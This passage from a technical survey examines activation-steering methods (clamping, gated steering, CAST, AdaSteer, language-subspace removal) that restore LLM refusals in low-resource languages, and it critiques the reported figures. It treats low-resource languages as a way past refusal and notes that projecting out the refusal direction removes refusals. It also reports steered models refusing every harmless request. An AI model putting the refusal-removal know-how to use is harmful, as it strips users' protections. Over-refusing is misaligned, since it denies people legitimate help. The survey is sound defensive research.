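The steering strength may not transfer either. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined the related problem of steering a model toward positive or negative text, in 11 languages and three model families. In mid- and low-resource languages, vectors derived from English did worse than vectors built from word lists in many languages at once. These lists are easy to make because they need only single words marked as positive or negative, not labelled sentences. For models that specialised heavily in one language, a word list in that language alone worked even better.

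That study attributes the failures to the fact that activations in a low-resource language can occupy a more compact region than those in English. Suppose English activations typically vary by 10 units along some direction and Khmer activations by 2. A shift of 5 units is half the normal range in English but two and a half times the normal range in Khmer. It can move the Khmer activation outside the range that normally occurs in the model, which then produces broken text. The study calls this linguistic collapse.

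The result concerns sentiment, so its details may not hold for refusal. It is still a second reason to interpret compliance rates carefully, since they can fall because the model's output has broken down. A fixed steering strength that is too weak in one language and ruins the output in another would look like partial success in both.

### Clamping to a minimum score

Latent Space Refusal Anchoring replaces the fixed push with a minimum. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, computes the direction from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English requests and rescales it to length one. Writing v for this direction and a for the minimum score, the rule is

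h′ = h + max(0, a − h·v)·v.

If an activation's score along v is already at least a, the rule leaves the activation unchanged. Otherwise, it adds just enough of v to raise the score to a, an operation called clamping.

The two-dimensional example from the first section, in which the model refused anything scoring above 5, shows how this differs from ordinary addition. Suppose the two averages in that example come from English requests and the minimum is 6. The harmful low-resource request scores 4, so the rule adds 2·v.

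| Activation | Score before | After adding 2·v | After clamping to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmful request, English | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Harmful request, low-resource language | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Harmless request, low-resource language | 3.4 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Average harmless request, English | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Clamping leaves harmful English requests unchanged, while addition pushes them further toward refusal than necessary. Clamping also adjusts the size of the push for each request, which helps if some languages start further from refusal than others.

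The last two rows show the drawback of clamping. It raises the lowest scores the most, and harmless requests have the lowest scores. Addition preserves the distance between the harmful and the harmless request in the low-resource language, whereas clamping moves both to exactly 6. In this simplified model, a minimum above 5 makes the language model refuse every request, and a minimum below 5 produces no new refusals. The rule is also the same for every language, so leaving it on for English will affect English speakers too.

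A real model can do better than this because its output depends on more than one direction. Clamping leaves the rest of the activation intact, and later layers can still use it to tell a recipe from a bomb plan. Any remaining ability to refuse only harmful requests has to come from that part of the activation, so only a test on harmless requests can establish whether clamping is usable.

### Results in African languages

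Faruna tested four models on Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, Igala, Swahili and Arabic. Faruna calls the first four languages low-resource but gives no numerical criterion. Igala, which has over two million speakers in Nigeria, had not previously appeared in safety research. The test set had 100 harmful requests per language (90 in Igala) and 50 harmless ones. The gains below are increases in refusal of harmful requests at the steering strength that worked best for each language. This somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because an operator would have to choose the strength in advance.

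| Model | Language | Gain in harmful refusal (points) | Harmless refusal after clamping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yoruba | 100 | not measured |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Igala | 100 | not measured |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Igbo | 99 | not measured |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Hausa | 96 | not measured |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Arabic | −20 | not measured |
| Mistral-7B | Igala | 75 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | Yoruba | 25 | 8 |
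| Llama-3-8B | Igala | 81 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yoruba | 81 | 100 |

As the worked example predicts, clamping made Llama-3-8B refuse every harmless request in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Swahili, and nearly every one in Hausa and Arabic. The best result in the paper is Mistral's in Igala, where it gained 75 points and refused only three of the 50 harmless requests.

Faruna reports enough data on Qwen2.5-7B to calculate selectivity by adding each gain to the pre-steering refusal rate. These figures are for the highest steering strength tested.

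| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful refusal before (%) | Harmful refusal after (%) | Harmless refusal after (%) | Selectivity after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 22 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Igala | 2 | 51 | 6 | 45 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Hausa | 4 | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Swahili | 2 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Arabic | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Hausa shows the largest gain, at 51 points, but clamping is barely selective there because the model now refuses half of all requests, including harmless ones. In Igbo and Igala, clamping does seem to have made Qwen refuse harmful requests in particular. The abstract's statement that refusals of harmless requests stay below 8% on Mistral and Qwen doesn't fit the Hausa and Yoruba rows. Under Faruna's own limit of fewer than 10% of harmless requests refused, the best available gain is 10 points in Hausa and 4 in Yoruba.

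To repair Llama-3-8B, Faruna replaced the direction with a narrower one from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. Faruna used a public autoencoder for Llama-3-8B and chose the layer 12 feature that differed most between harmful and harmless English requests. This feature never activated on the harmless ones.

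Clamping along this single feature raised refusal of harmful requests by 70 points in Igbo, 62 in Igala, 53 in Hausa, 20 in Swahili and 6 in Yoruba. The idea is sensible because a single feature may isolate the part that concerns harm, while a difference of means contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of requests, including vocabulary and tone. But Faruna built this variant solely to reduce refusals of harmless requests, and did not count those refusals when testing it.

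Instead of that count, Faruna offers an indirect argument based on KL divergence, which measures how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities. The argument is that a divergence below 1 on harmless requests rules out mass refusal. The Qwen results contradict this, since the divergence in Hausa was only 0.49 when the model refused half of the harmless requests. The two largest gains from the single feature also came with divergences above 1 (2.35 in Igbo and 1.35 in Igala), so the argument wouldn't apply to them even if it were correct.

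### How far to trust the clamping results

Several of the paper's figures can't be right, because the refusal rate before steering plus the gain exceeds 100%. On Llama-3-8B, Faruna reports a starting rate of 30% and a gain of 80 points for Igbo, which makes 110%. The totals for Hausa, Swahili and Arabic are 104%, 108% and 111%. Perhaps the starting rates and gains come from separate runs, but the paper doesn't explain the mismatch. The affected results all come from the configuration that refused nearly everything, so the practical conclusion about Llama-3-8B still holds, but the errors lower confidence in the figures that can't be checked this way.

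The 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate for harmful requests rose by 100 points in Yoruba and Igala, which means it went from refusing none of them to refusing all of them. Faruna doesn't report the starting rates or how often the model refused harmless requests, and infers that it remained useful from "near-zero" KL divergence. But the reported divergences are 3.53 for Yoruba and 2.58 for Igala, both above Faruna's limit of 2.5. The Yoruba value is closer to the 4.85 of Llama-3-8B, which refused every harmless request, than to Mistral's 1.43. The Igala value is about midway between those two models' values (4.64 and 0.61). The paper's most striking results may therefore come from a model that refused every request, including harmless ones.

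The refusal counts are also uncertain, because some flagged replies said only that the model was unsure of the language. Faruna read 128 outputs to separate these replies from genuine refusals. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 92% of the flagged refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were genuine. For the smaller models, most flagged refusals were statements of not understanding, so Faruna calls their gains upper bounds. Such a reply does withhold dangerous help, but it would seem strange to a Yoruba speaker whose earlier questions the model had answered. It also suggests that steering impaired the model's understanding of the language more than it restored its ability to judge whether a request was safe. One person did all the labelling, so the study has no measure of agreement between labellers.

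Faruna draws a rule of thumb from the experiments: steering works when the model already refuses between 10% and 65% of harmful requests in the language. Such a rule would help operators predict whether steering will work, but Qwen's results contradict it. Qwen initially refused 2%, 4% and 1% of harmful requests in Igala, Hausa and Yoruba, and steering raised those rates by 49, 51 and 35 points. Faruna attributes failures at low starting rates to a "ceiling effect", but a low refusal rate leaves the most room for improvement. Ivanova's results don't support the lower limit either, because compliance fell by 49 points in Tajik, where the model had been refusing only 8% of harmful requests.

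The paper's claim about general ability has a similar problem. The abstract states that accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, fell by less than 0.35 points at every effective strength. The detailed results include a drop of 0.98 points for Mistral, measured at a strength of 2, although Mistral's gains came at a strength of 25. A one-point drop would be acceptable, but nobody measured the drop at 25, the strength an operator would use.

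The disagreement over Arabic matters most, since Arabic has far more speakers than the other five languages. Faruna reports that clamping made models of every architecture refuse fewer harmful Arabic requests, and warns operators not to use it for Arabic. Clamping the single feature lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate by 48 points, and by 83 at a higher strength. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* attributes this to geometry, on the grounds that clamping failed in Arabic both on Llama-3, which refused 80–90% of the requests before clamping, and on Qwen, which refused 11%.

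The geometric explanation is weak. Faruna measures the distance between the average harmful activation in English and in each other language, on a scale where 0 means the two point the same way and 1 means they are at right angles. Arabic, at 0.90, is closer to English than Yoruba and Swahili, both at 0.95, yet Faruna counts Yoruba among the languages where the method works. The method also does not always fail in Arabic, since one of the paper's results for Llama-3-8B is a gain of 21 points there.

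Wang and colleagues tested 14 languages, including Arabic, and found that adding the English direction consistently lowered compliance. They also used Qwen2.5-7B, and in their test the unsteered model answered only 16.3% of harmful Arabic requests, which implies that it refused more than 80%. In Faruna's test, the same model refused 11%. The two studies used different requests, and Faruna generated answers with an unusually strong penalty on repeated words, which can distort what a model writes. Still, a gap of about 70 points before any steering suggests that they measured different behaviour. Until someone repeats the Arabic test with a common set of requests and a common judge, an operator serving Arabic speakers should take Faruna's warning as a reason to test the exact model and steering strength before turning steering on.

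## Detecting harm in the activations first, then steering

Steering a model on every request can make it refuse requests for recipes as well as requests about weapons. A gate, which is a classifier applied to a request's activations before the model answers, avoids this by determining whether to steer and in which direction.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) developed this idea for English in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, which introduced a method called CAST. CAST uses two vectors. Adding the behaviour vector makes the model refuse. Lee and colleagues computed it by comparing activations for the same instructions followed by openings such as "Sorry I can't" or "Sure!". The condition vector, computed from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and the same number of everyday instructions, captures how harmful prompts differ from harmless ones.

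When a request arrives, the program projects the request's activation at one layer onto the condition vector and measures the cosine similarity between the activation and this projection. If the similarity falls on the harmful side of a threshold, the program adds the behaviour vector throughout the answer. Otherwise it does not steer the model. An automatic search over the training prompts chooses the layer, the threshold and which side of the threshold counts as harmful.

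CAST worked well in English. In Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, it raised refusals of harmful requests from 19.3% to 83.3% and refusals of harmless ones only from 1.0% to 2.4%. The similarity threshold for that model was 0.048, so even a small systematic shift in the activations, which a change of language may well cause, could alter which requests cross it.

### A signal that is present but shifted

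Aziz and colleagues argue that this happens in low-resource languages. They computed one harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages. To check that it affects refusal, they projected it out, which reduced refusal of harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama. They then scored requests in all 23 languages along this direction. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the lowest values in low-resource languages were far above chance. Some of the high values came from languages in which the model rarely refused.

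But the scores were lower in those languages. A harmful Khmer request may score well above a harmless Khmer one and still fall below the level at which the model refuses in English. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to weaker representations of harm.

A numerical example shows how a shift in scores can hide a good signal. Suppose that in English, harmful requests score 2 on average and harmless ones 0, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model refuses any request scoring above 1. It then refuses 84% of harmful requests. Now suppose that every score drops by 1.5 in a low-resource language.

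| Scores | Threshold | Harmful above it (%) | Harmless above it (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 84 | 16 | 0.92 |
| Both groups 1.5 lower | 1 | 31 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Both groups 1.5 lower | −0.5 | 84 | 16 | 0.92 |
| Harmful 1.5 lower, harmless 1 lower | −0.25 | 77 | 23 | 0.86 |

With the old threshold, the model refuses only 31% of harmful requests, even though the two groups are as far apart as before. Moving the threshold to −0.5 fully restores the original result without teaching the model anything about harm in the new language.

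The last row is probably closer to what Aziz and colleagues observed, because in their data the drop is clearest for harmful requests. When harmful scores fall further than harmless ones, the groups overlap more and no threshold recovers all of the loss. Even with an AUC of 0.85, if the scores follow bell curves like these, a threshold midway between the two averages would flag nearly a quarter of harmless requests.

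A downward shift can't be the whole explanation either, because it would also reduce refusals of harmless requests. Instead, the three models' average refusal rate on harmless requests rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to 10% in low-resource ones. Yoruba contributes a lot to the low-resource average, which is still 6.5% without it.

A second experiment is more consistent with the shift. Aziz and colleagues added increasing multiples of the direction to Qwen's activations. Refusal of harmful requests recovered in low-resource languages, but it peaked at a larger multiple than in high-resource ones, as one would expect if the scores start lower.

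### How the gate works

An operator can't change the model's own refusal threshold without changing its weights, but can set a separate classifier's threshold for each language. When the classifier detects harm, the operator can push the activations far enough to trigger a refusal. Aziz and colleagues build their gate as follows.

1. For each of the ten high-resource languages, compute a harmfulness direction from 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, using the activation at the last token of the request.
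2. Find ten perpendicular directions that span the same space as those ten, using a standard matrix method called singular value decomposition. This is the "rank-10 subspace".
3. Score each request along the ten directions, which reduces an activation of several thousand numbers to ten.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the ten scores by a learned weight and adds them up. A higher total means that the request looks more harmful. The training data are the high-resource requests, plus up to 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language.
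5. Choose the threshold on the total that best separates the harmful and harmless examples, as measured by F1.
6. When a new request's total is above the threshold, add a multiple of the pooled harmfulness direction to its activation. When the total is below it, project that direction out.

The strength of the push is the distance from the lower quartile of harmless scores to the upper quartile of harmful ones, both taken from high-resource data alone. In the numerical example, the quartiles are −0.67 and 2.67, so the push is about 3.35. It would lift the average harmful low-resource request from 0.5 to 3.85, well past the English average of 2. The push is large because it has to work for requests that start with unusually low scores.

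Projecting the direction out makes the model less likely to refuse harmless requests. But if the gate mislabels a harmful request as harmless, the projection removes part of the signal that might have led the model to refuse on its own. CAST leaves the activations unchanged in that case.

Calibration needs few examples. For a gate with a single direction, one or two examples per class in the target language often improved F1. Reusing the high-resource direction usually worked better than computing a new one from those examples. Ten directions did somewhat better than one. Across all the calibration sizes that Aziz and colleagues tried, from none to 64 examples per class, average F1 in low-resource languages rose from 0.78 to 0.81.

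The average includes a weak result for Llama, whose ten-direction gate scored 0.72, compared with 0.90 for Gemma's and 0.82 for Qwen's. On PolyRefuse's mix of harmful and harmless requests, a gate that flagged everything would score 0.70. Llama's gate also transferred poorly between low-resource languages. Its F1 averaged 0.63 when the calibration examples came from a different low-resource language than the requests, and 0.80 when the languages matched. For Gemma, the language of the examples made almost no difference (0.908 and 0.912). An operator who uses Llama would therefore need examples from each language.

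### Results in six low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues compared the gate on their six low-resource languages with adapted versions of CAST and of AdaSteer, a method that varies the strength of steering with each request. Both adapted methods received the same high-resource data and the same 32 examples per class. The table gives selectivity averaged over the six languages.

| Selectivity (points) | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
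|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| Gate, high-resource data only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Gate, plus 32 examples per class | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Adapted CAST | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| Adapted AdaSteer | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |

The gate had the highest selectivity in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language. It averaged 54.5, about 20 points above the 34.0 average without steering. Adapted CAST averaged 33.6, so it gained nothing over the unsteered models. With the gate, the models refused 67.2% of harmful requests, up from 43.9%, and 12.7% of harmless ones, up from 9.9%.

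With high-resource data alone, the gate improved Qwen and Gemma considerably but made Llama worse. Llama's refusal of harmful requests fell in all six languages, most sharply in Khmer, from 44.8% to 25.3%. This is what one would expect if a badly set threshold labeled harmful requests as harmless and the program then projected out the direction that supports refusal. Adding the 64 target-language examples brought Llama well above its starting point. An operator with no examples in a language can't tell beforehand whether the gate will help or hurt, so some target-language data seems necessary in practice, if only for testing.

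Even the best version of the gate works poorly in some languages. In Amharic, Qwen's refusal of harmful requests rose from 4.4% to only 32.2%. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 87.2% of harmful requests but also 48.6% of harmless ones. In Sinhala, its refusal of harmless requests rose from 11.6% to 25.6%. Gemma did much better in Swahili, refusing 96.7% of harmful requests and 3.6% of harmless ones, but it already refused 86.2% and 1.0% before steering.

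### Why CAST and AdaSteer did badly

Adapted CAST failed in opposite ways on Qwen and Llama. On Qwen, it barely changed the average refusal rate for harmful prompts, which went from 28.8% to 28.9%. On Llama, it raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts from 5.9% to 30.0%.

Other researchers have found both problems with CAST's trigger. In *AlphaSteer* (2025), the trigger fired too readily. On Llama-3.1-8B, it classed most mathematics problems as harmful, so CAST made the model refuse them, and accuracy on two mathematics tests dropped to zero. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which used CAST to reduce toxic text, the trigger missed most of the relevant requests, so making the steering stronger had little effect. Each paper proposes a competing method, so the researchers had little reason to tune CAST as carefully as their own. Still, the failures are consistent with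 the idea that a threshold set on one kind of text can be badly wrong for another.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, replaced the yes-or-no trigger with two pushes whose strengths depend on the request. They took the mean activation of harmful requests that the model refused and subtracted the mean of those it answered, which gives the reverse of Wang and colleagues' jailbreak vector. The lower a request scores along this direction, the harder AdaSteer pushes it toward refusal. A separate push toward answering grows as the request comes to resemble harmless requests that the model answers. Each strength is a linear function of a score,

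strength = w × score + b,

and Zhao and colleagues fitted w and b to the pushes that individual requests had needed. They capped the strengths because very large ones can break the output.

Zhao and colleagues reported that refusal of 100 harmful requests in low-resource languages rose from 67% to 100% in Llama, from 14% to 90% in Qwen and from 1% to 86% in Gemma. CAST lowered refusal of the same requests to 46% in Llama and 9% in Qwen. But Zhao and colleagues measured refusal of harmless requests only on XSTest and OKTest, which contain safe English questions with alarming words. They didn't test harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so their results couldn't show whether the models had begun to refuse everything in those languages.

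Aziz and colleagues' results suggest that indiscriminate refusal explains much of AdaSteer's success in those languages. With the original AdaSteer data, Qwen refused about 60% of harmless requests across the six languages. In Amharic, it refused 81.6% of harmless requests and 71.9% of harmful ones. One possible reason is that activations in Amharic score lower than those in English regardless of content. AdaSteer's formula would then push every Amharic request harder toward refusal, as though each were an attack.

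AdaSteer's figure of 6.8, however, may reflect the adaptation more than the method. With its original data, AdaSteer's selectivity averaged about 29 points, which is still lower than with no steering. Giving the method more relevant data should not have made it so much worse. CAST's selectivity rose slightly, from about 31 with its original data to 33.6.

### The failures that remain

The model can still fail to refuse a harmful request for two reasons. Either the gate labels the request harmless, or it labels the request harmful but steering doesn't produce a refusal. Aziz and colleagues counted both kinds of failure for the version with 32 examples per class.

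| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests still not refused (%) | 37.3 | 9.2 | 52.0 |
| Share of these due to a gate error (%) | 32.2 | 93.7 | 49.7 |
| Share that the gate flagged and the model still didn't refuse (%) | 67.8 | 6.3 | 50.3 |

When the gate flags a harmful request, steering almost always makes Gemma refuse it. Nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures are gate errors, so a better classifier would fix most of them. Qwen's main problem is steering. In Amharic, its gate flagged 83.6% of harmful requests, yet more than half of all harmful requests were flagged and still not refused.

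Qwen refused 70% of the harmful requests that its gate flagged, Llama refused 61%, and Gemma refused 99%. If steering works equally well on the requests that the gates missed, perfect detection would raise refusal of harmful requests only to about those levels. Recalibrating the gates, the remedy suggested by the shift in scores, would therefore nearly solve the problem for Gemma but only partly solve it for Qwen and Llama.

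Some of the requests that Qwen and Llama failed to refuse may not have led to dangerous answers. Aziz and colleagues instructed the judge, GPT-4o-mini, to count garbled or irrelevant text as a non-refusal. Strong steering can damage the output, so some of these failures may be broken text. They don't report how many.

Missed harmful requests and wrongly refused harmless ones both cluster near the gate's threshold. Harmful requests that the model still failed to refuse were closer to the threshold on average than those that steering corrected. Harmless requests that the model began to refuse were also closer than those it continued to answer. An operator could therefore send borderline requests to a slower, more accurate check, such as a translator with an English guard, though none of these studies tested this.

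### Requests from outside PolyRefuse

The 64 calibration examples and the test requests all come from PolyRefuse, so the gate may have learned to recognize features of that collection, such as the style of Google Translate, as well as features of the language. Aziz and colleagues checked this with MultiJail, whose requests were translated by native speakers, and with IndoSafety, which contains harmful requests in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Native speakers wrote or edited the IndoSafety requests, some of which cover local topics such as regional separatism and religious tension.

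They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful requests flagged and the share of harmless requests passed. Random guessing scores 0.5. Gemma's best classifier scored 0.933 on MultiJail and 0.902 on IndoSafety. On IndoSafety, Qwen's best classifier scored 0.893, but Llama's scored only 0.713. The best classifiers for Qwen and Gemma used a single direction and one example per class from the target language, so those two models may not need the ten-direction version.

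The main reservation is that neither collection came with matching harmless requests, so Aziz and colleagues paired the harmful ones with translated everyday instructions from PolyRefuse. A request for advice about separatism differs from a request for a pasta recipe in many ways besides harm, and a classifier could use any of those differences to separate them. Harmless questions on the same topics, such as the history of a separatist movement, would be a better test.

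They also ran the full defence on IndoSafety's harmful requests and compared it with steering every request.

| Harmful refusal on IndoSafety (%) | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.0 | 14.9 | 16.2 |
| Gate | 68.1 | 88.7 | 60.4 |
| Steering every request | 71.5 | 92.7 | 62.4 |

These are large gains on requests not used to compute the direction. The gate missed only about 5% of harmful requests, so gated steering did almost as well as steering every request. But a gate that flagged 95% of all requests would produce the same table, and this experiment has no harmless requests to rule that out. The concern is greatest for Llama. If its gate missed 5.5% of harmful requests and had a balanced accuracy of 0.713, it must have flagged about half of the harmless ones. This estimate is tentative because the two figures may come from differently calibrated gates.

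On requests about local topics, steering fails more often than detection. The gates missed at most 3.3% of 1,316 region-specific requests. But after the gate had flagged them and the program had added the direction, Qwen still failed to refuse 39.4% of these requests, Llama 49.8% and Gemma 8.2%.

### Speed and general ability

The gate adds little running time because it needs only ten scores per request and one vector operation at one layer. When Aziz and colleagues timed answers of 128 tokens on a single graphics card, the gate slowed generation by 0.7% in Gemma, 1.8% in Qwen and 2.2% in Llama. Adapted CAST slowed it by 3.4% to 13.6%, and adapted AdaSteer by 8.7% to 10.1%. The gate also needs no second model in memory, whereas translating first requires a translator and usually a guard.

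The evidence that steering preserves general ability is weak. Aziz and colleagues used Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU exam, which covers four of their six languages. Average accuracy rose by 0.4 points in Qwen and 0.6 in Gemma, and didn't change in Llama. But the questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and the models scored between 23.0% and 34.5% before steering. Gemma got 23.0% in Yoruba both before and after. Accuracy that is already at chance has little room to fall, so only Llama's results in Swahili, Amharic and Sinhala provide much reassurance. Llama started between 30% and 35% in those languages and lost at most 0.3 points. The refusal rates on harmless requests are a better measure of how steering affects users, although even a small rate matters when nearly all real requests are harmless.

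### Classifying without steering

An operator can also skip the steering and return a fixed refusal whenever the classifier flags a request. This would block the flagged requests that the model still doesn't refuse after steering. By Aziz and colleagues' counts, it would raise the refusal rate for harmful requests on PolyRefuse from about 63% to 88% in Qwen and from 48% to 74% in Llama, but would hardly change it in Gemma. However, it would also refuse every harmless request that the classifier flags, whereas a steered model may still answer such a request.

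Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built a classifier of this kind, which they later published as *MULTIGUARD* at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. It starts by looking for the layer at which a sentence and its translation have the most similar activations. For each layer, it calculates

U-Score = average similarity of translation pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs,

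using cosine similarity. Subtracting the similarity of unrelated sentences matters because a layer that represented every sentence alike would otherwise get a perfect score. In Llama-3.3-70B, the best layer was 57 out of 81. A small neural network with two hidden layers then reads the request's average activation at that layer and labels it harmful or harmless.

The choice of layer affects the classifier's accuracy, which averaged 73.4% with layer 57 and 59.1% with the last layer on four test sets of toxic text. Aziz and colleagues instead choose their layer by its effect on refusal, which makes sense for a method that also has to steer.

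Verma and colleagues trained the network on 2,800 English examples and their machine translations. Their study covers 73 "languages" (53 natural languages and 20 ciphers or other encodings of English), and they used 37 of them for training. OMNIGuard's accuracy averaged 86.4% across six multilingual test sets, compared with 83.2% for PolyGuard, a multilingual guard trained on 1.9 million examples. On MultiJail alone, OMNIGuard scored 93.8% and PolyGuard 82.0%. On English test sets translated into languages it had not seen in training, OMNIGuard scored 81.9%, compared with 75.1% for a version of PolyGuard retrained on the same 37 languages.

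The averages make OMNIGuard look more accurate than it may be in use. One guard in the comparison flagged almost nothing and scored between 0% and 0.2% on four of the six sets, including MultiJail, so those sets must consist almost entirely of harmful text. High accuracy on them shows that a guard catches harmful requests, but it doesn't measure false alarms. The other two sets, Thai and Ukrainian social-media text, contain both harmful and harmless text. OMNIGuard scored 68.7% and 73.1% on them, and PolyGuard did slightly better on both. The four harmful sets may be closer to jailbreak requests than toxic comments are, but an operator also needs to know how many harmless requests the guard would block.

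To compare OMNIGuard's design with their own, Aziz and colleagues trained both on the same high-resource requests and gave both the same examples in each target language. Their simpler classifier was competitive or better, especially on Qwen.

OMNIGuard's speed is less open to doubt. Verma and colleagues found that it classified a set of harmful requests in 0.04 seconds, compared with 4.85 seconds for DuoGuard, the next fastest guard, and 87.25 seconds for Llama Guard 3. This figure excludes the time the main model takes to produce the activations, but an operator who intends to answer the requests has to run the model anyway.

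## Removing the language component or mapping activations onto English

A gate compensates for the lower harmfulness scores of requests in low-resource languages. If the language component of the activation causes these lower scores, an operator could instead remove that component and rely on the model's own refusal behaviour. A harmful Swahili request would then have nearly the same activation as its English translation, and the later layers would produce a refusal for both.

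This approach has the advantage of needing only ordinary text in each language, with no harmful requests, examples of refusals or classifier. In Khmer, for example, ordinary text is much easier to find than safety data. There is also evidence that models already lose much of the language component in their middle layers without intervention. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) trained a classifier to identify the language of a text from the activations of a model that handles English and several Indian languages. Its accuracy fell from 99.6% at layer 1 to 40% at layer 11, then recovered to 96% by layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing.

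An operator can either remove the language component from activations or learn a mapping from each activation to its English counterpart. Both methods were developed to improve reasoning, and nearly all of the evidence is about reasoning and knowledge.

### Splitting the averages

The removal method comes from the team that built AdaSteer. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, proceed as follows.

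1. Run texts in several languages through the model and average the last-token activations at each layer, separately for each language. Zhao and colleagues used 7,500 mathematics problems, machine-translated into ten languages.
2. Split the averages into a part that all the languages share and a part that differs between them, keeping the two perpendicular. Singular value decomposition, which Aziz and colleagues also used for their gate, finds the few directions that account for most of the differences. These directions span the language subspace.
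3. While the model reads a prompt, subtract a fraction λ of whatever part of the activation lies in that subspace.

If u₁ to uₖ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, an activation h becomes

h′ = h − λ[u₁(u₁·h) + … + uₖ(uₖ·h)].

At λ = 1 this is the projecting out described earlier, and at λ = 0 nothing changes.

Suppose activations have two entries, and their averages over the same everyday sentences are (4, 1) in English and (4, 5) in Swahili. The averages differ only in the second entry, so the shared part is (4, 0) and the language direction is u = (0, 1). Removing the language component multiplies the second entry by 1 − λ. Suppose also that the refusal direction is r = (0.8, −0.6) and that the model refuses any request whose activation has a dot product with r above 2.5.

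| Request | Activation | Score before | Score at λ = 0.4 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | (6, 1) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Harmful, Swahili | (6, 5) | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Harmless, English | (3, 1) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Harmless, Swahili | (3, 5) | −0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

At a strength of 0.4, the model refuses the harmful Swahili request and still answers both harmless ones. Adding the refusal direction to every request could not do this, because the harmful Swahili request and the harmless English one both start at 1.8.

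The example works because the second entry of r is negative, which means that being in Swahili counts against refusal. In general, removing a single language direction u changes a request's score by

−λ(r·u)(u·h).

If the language and refusal directions were exactly perpendicular, r·u would be 0 and removing the language component would not change the refusal score. Removal might still help, because it could change how later layers process a Swahili activation in ways that this score doesn't capture. The method would work best if the language component interfered with refusal but carried no information about harm.

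### Better reasoning, and replies in English

Zhao and colleagues tested removing the language component on ten open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tests were school mathematics, commonsense puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and a translated version of the MMLU exam. They covered 11 languages in all, and Aziz and colleagues class only one of these, Swahili, as low-resource. Average accuracy rose for every model on every test, by 0.5 to 3.5 points in mathematics, 1.0 to 5.9 on the commonsense puzzles and 0.5 to 4.0 on MMLU. The table shows four of the models.

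| Average accuracy before and after removal (%) | Mathematics | Commonsense | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69.8 → 70.8 | 68.1 → 74.0 | 61.3 → 63.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.7 → 48.2 | 63.9 → 65.5 | 48.5 → 52.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84.2 → 85.4 | 85.1 → 88.0 | 73.9 → 76.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.3 → 84.6 | 86.8 → 88.2 | 76.3 → 79.1 |

In a model with 3 billion parameters, removal raised the mathematics average from 55.8% to 59.0%. Reinforcement learning on the 7,500 problems raised it to 60.3%, so removal achieved most of the gain without training. In Bengali, however, removal reached only 40.8%, compared with 53.2% for reinforcement learning.

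The results are impressively consistent across ten models, but the individual gains are small and probably slightly overstated, because Zhao and colleagues searched over intervention strengths and reported the best results they found. The mathematics test has 250 problems per language, so one point is two or three problems. In Swahili, the change ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.2, or eight problems. The unmodified 3-billion-parameter model scored 59.6% in Japanese in one comparison and 56.0% in another, a difference as large as most of the improvements.

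Scores in English also improved. Qwen-2.5-7B gained five points on the English commonsense puzzles, and bringing other languages closer to English can't explain that. Perhaps the subspace also contains something unrelated to language that interferes with these tasks.

The main side effect is that models increasingly reply in English, whatever the language of the prompt. As Zhao and colleagues removed more of the language component, the activations for other languages moved toward the English ones, and English replies became more common. At high removal strengths, the share of Thai prompts that QwQ-32B answered in Thai fell from about 90% to below 40%. The drop was smaller for high-resource languages.

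*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues at the company Goodfire, 2026) suggests a geometric reason for the drift. It found that later layers pull activations into distinct regions, and that the English region is much larger than the Chinese or Greek one. An activation displaced from its usual position is therefore more likely to end up in the English region than in any other.

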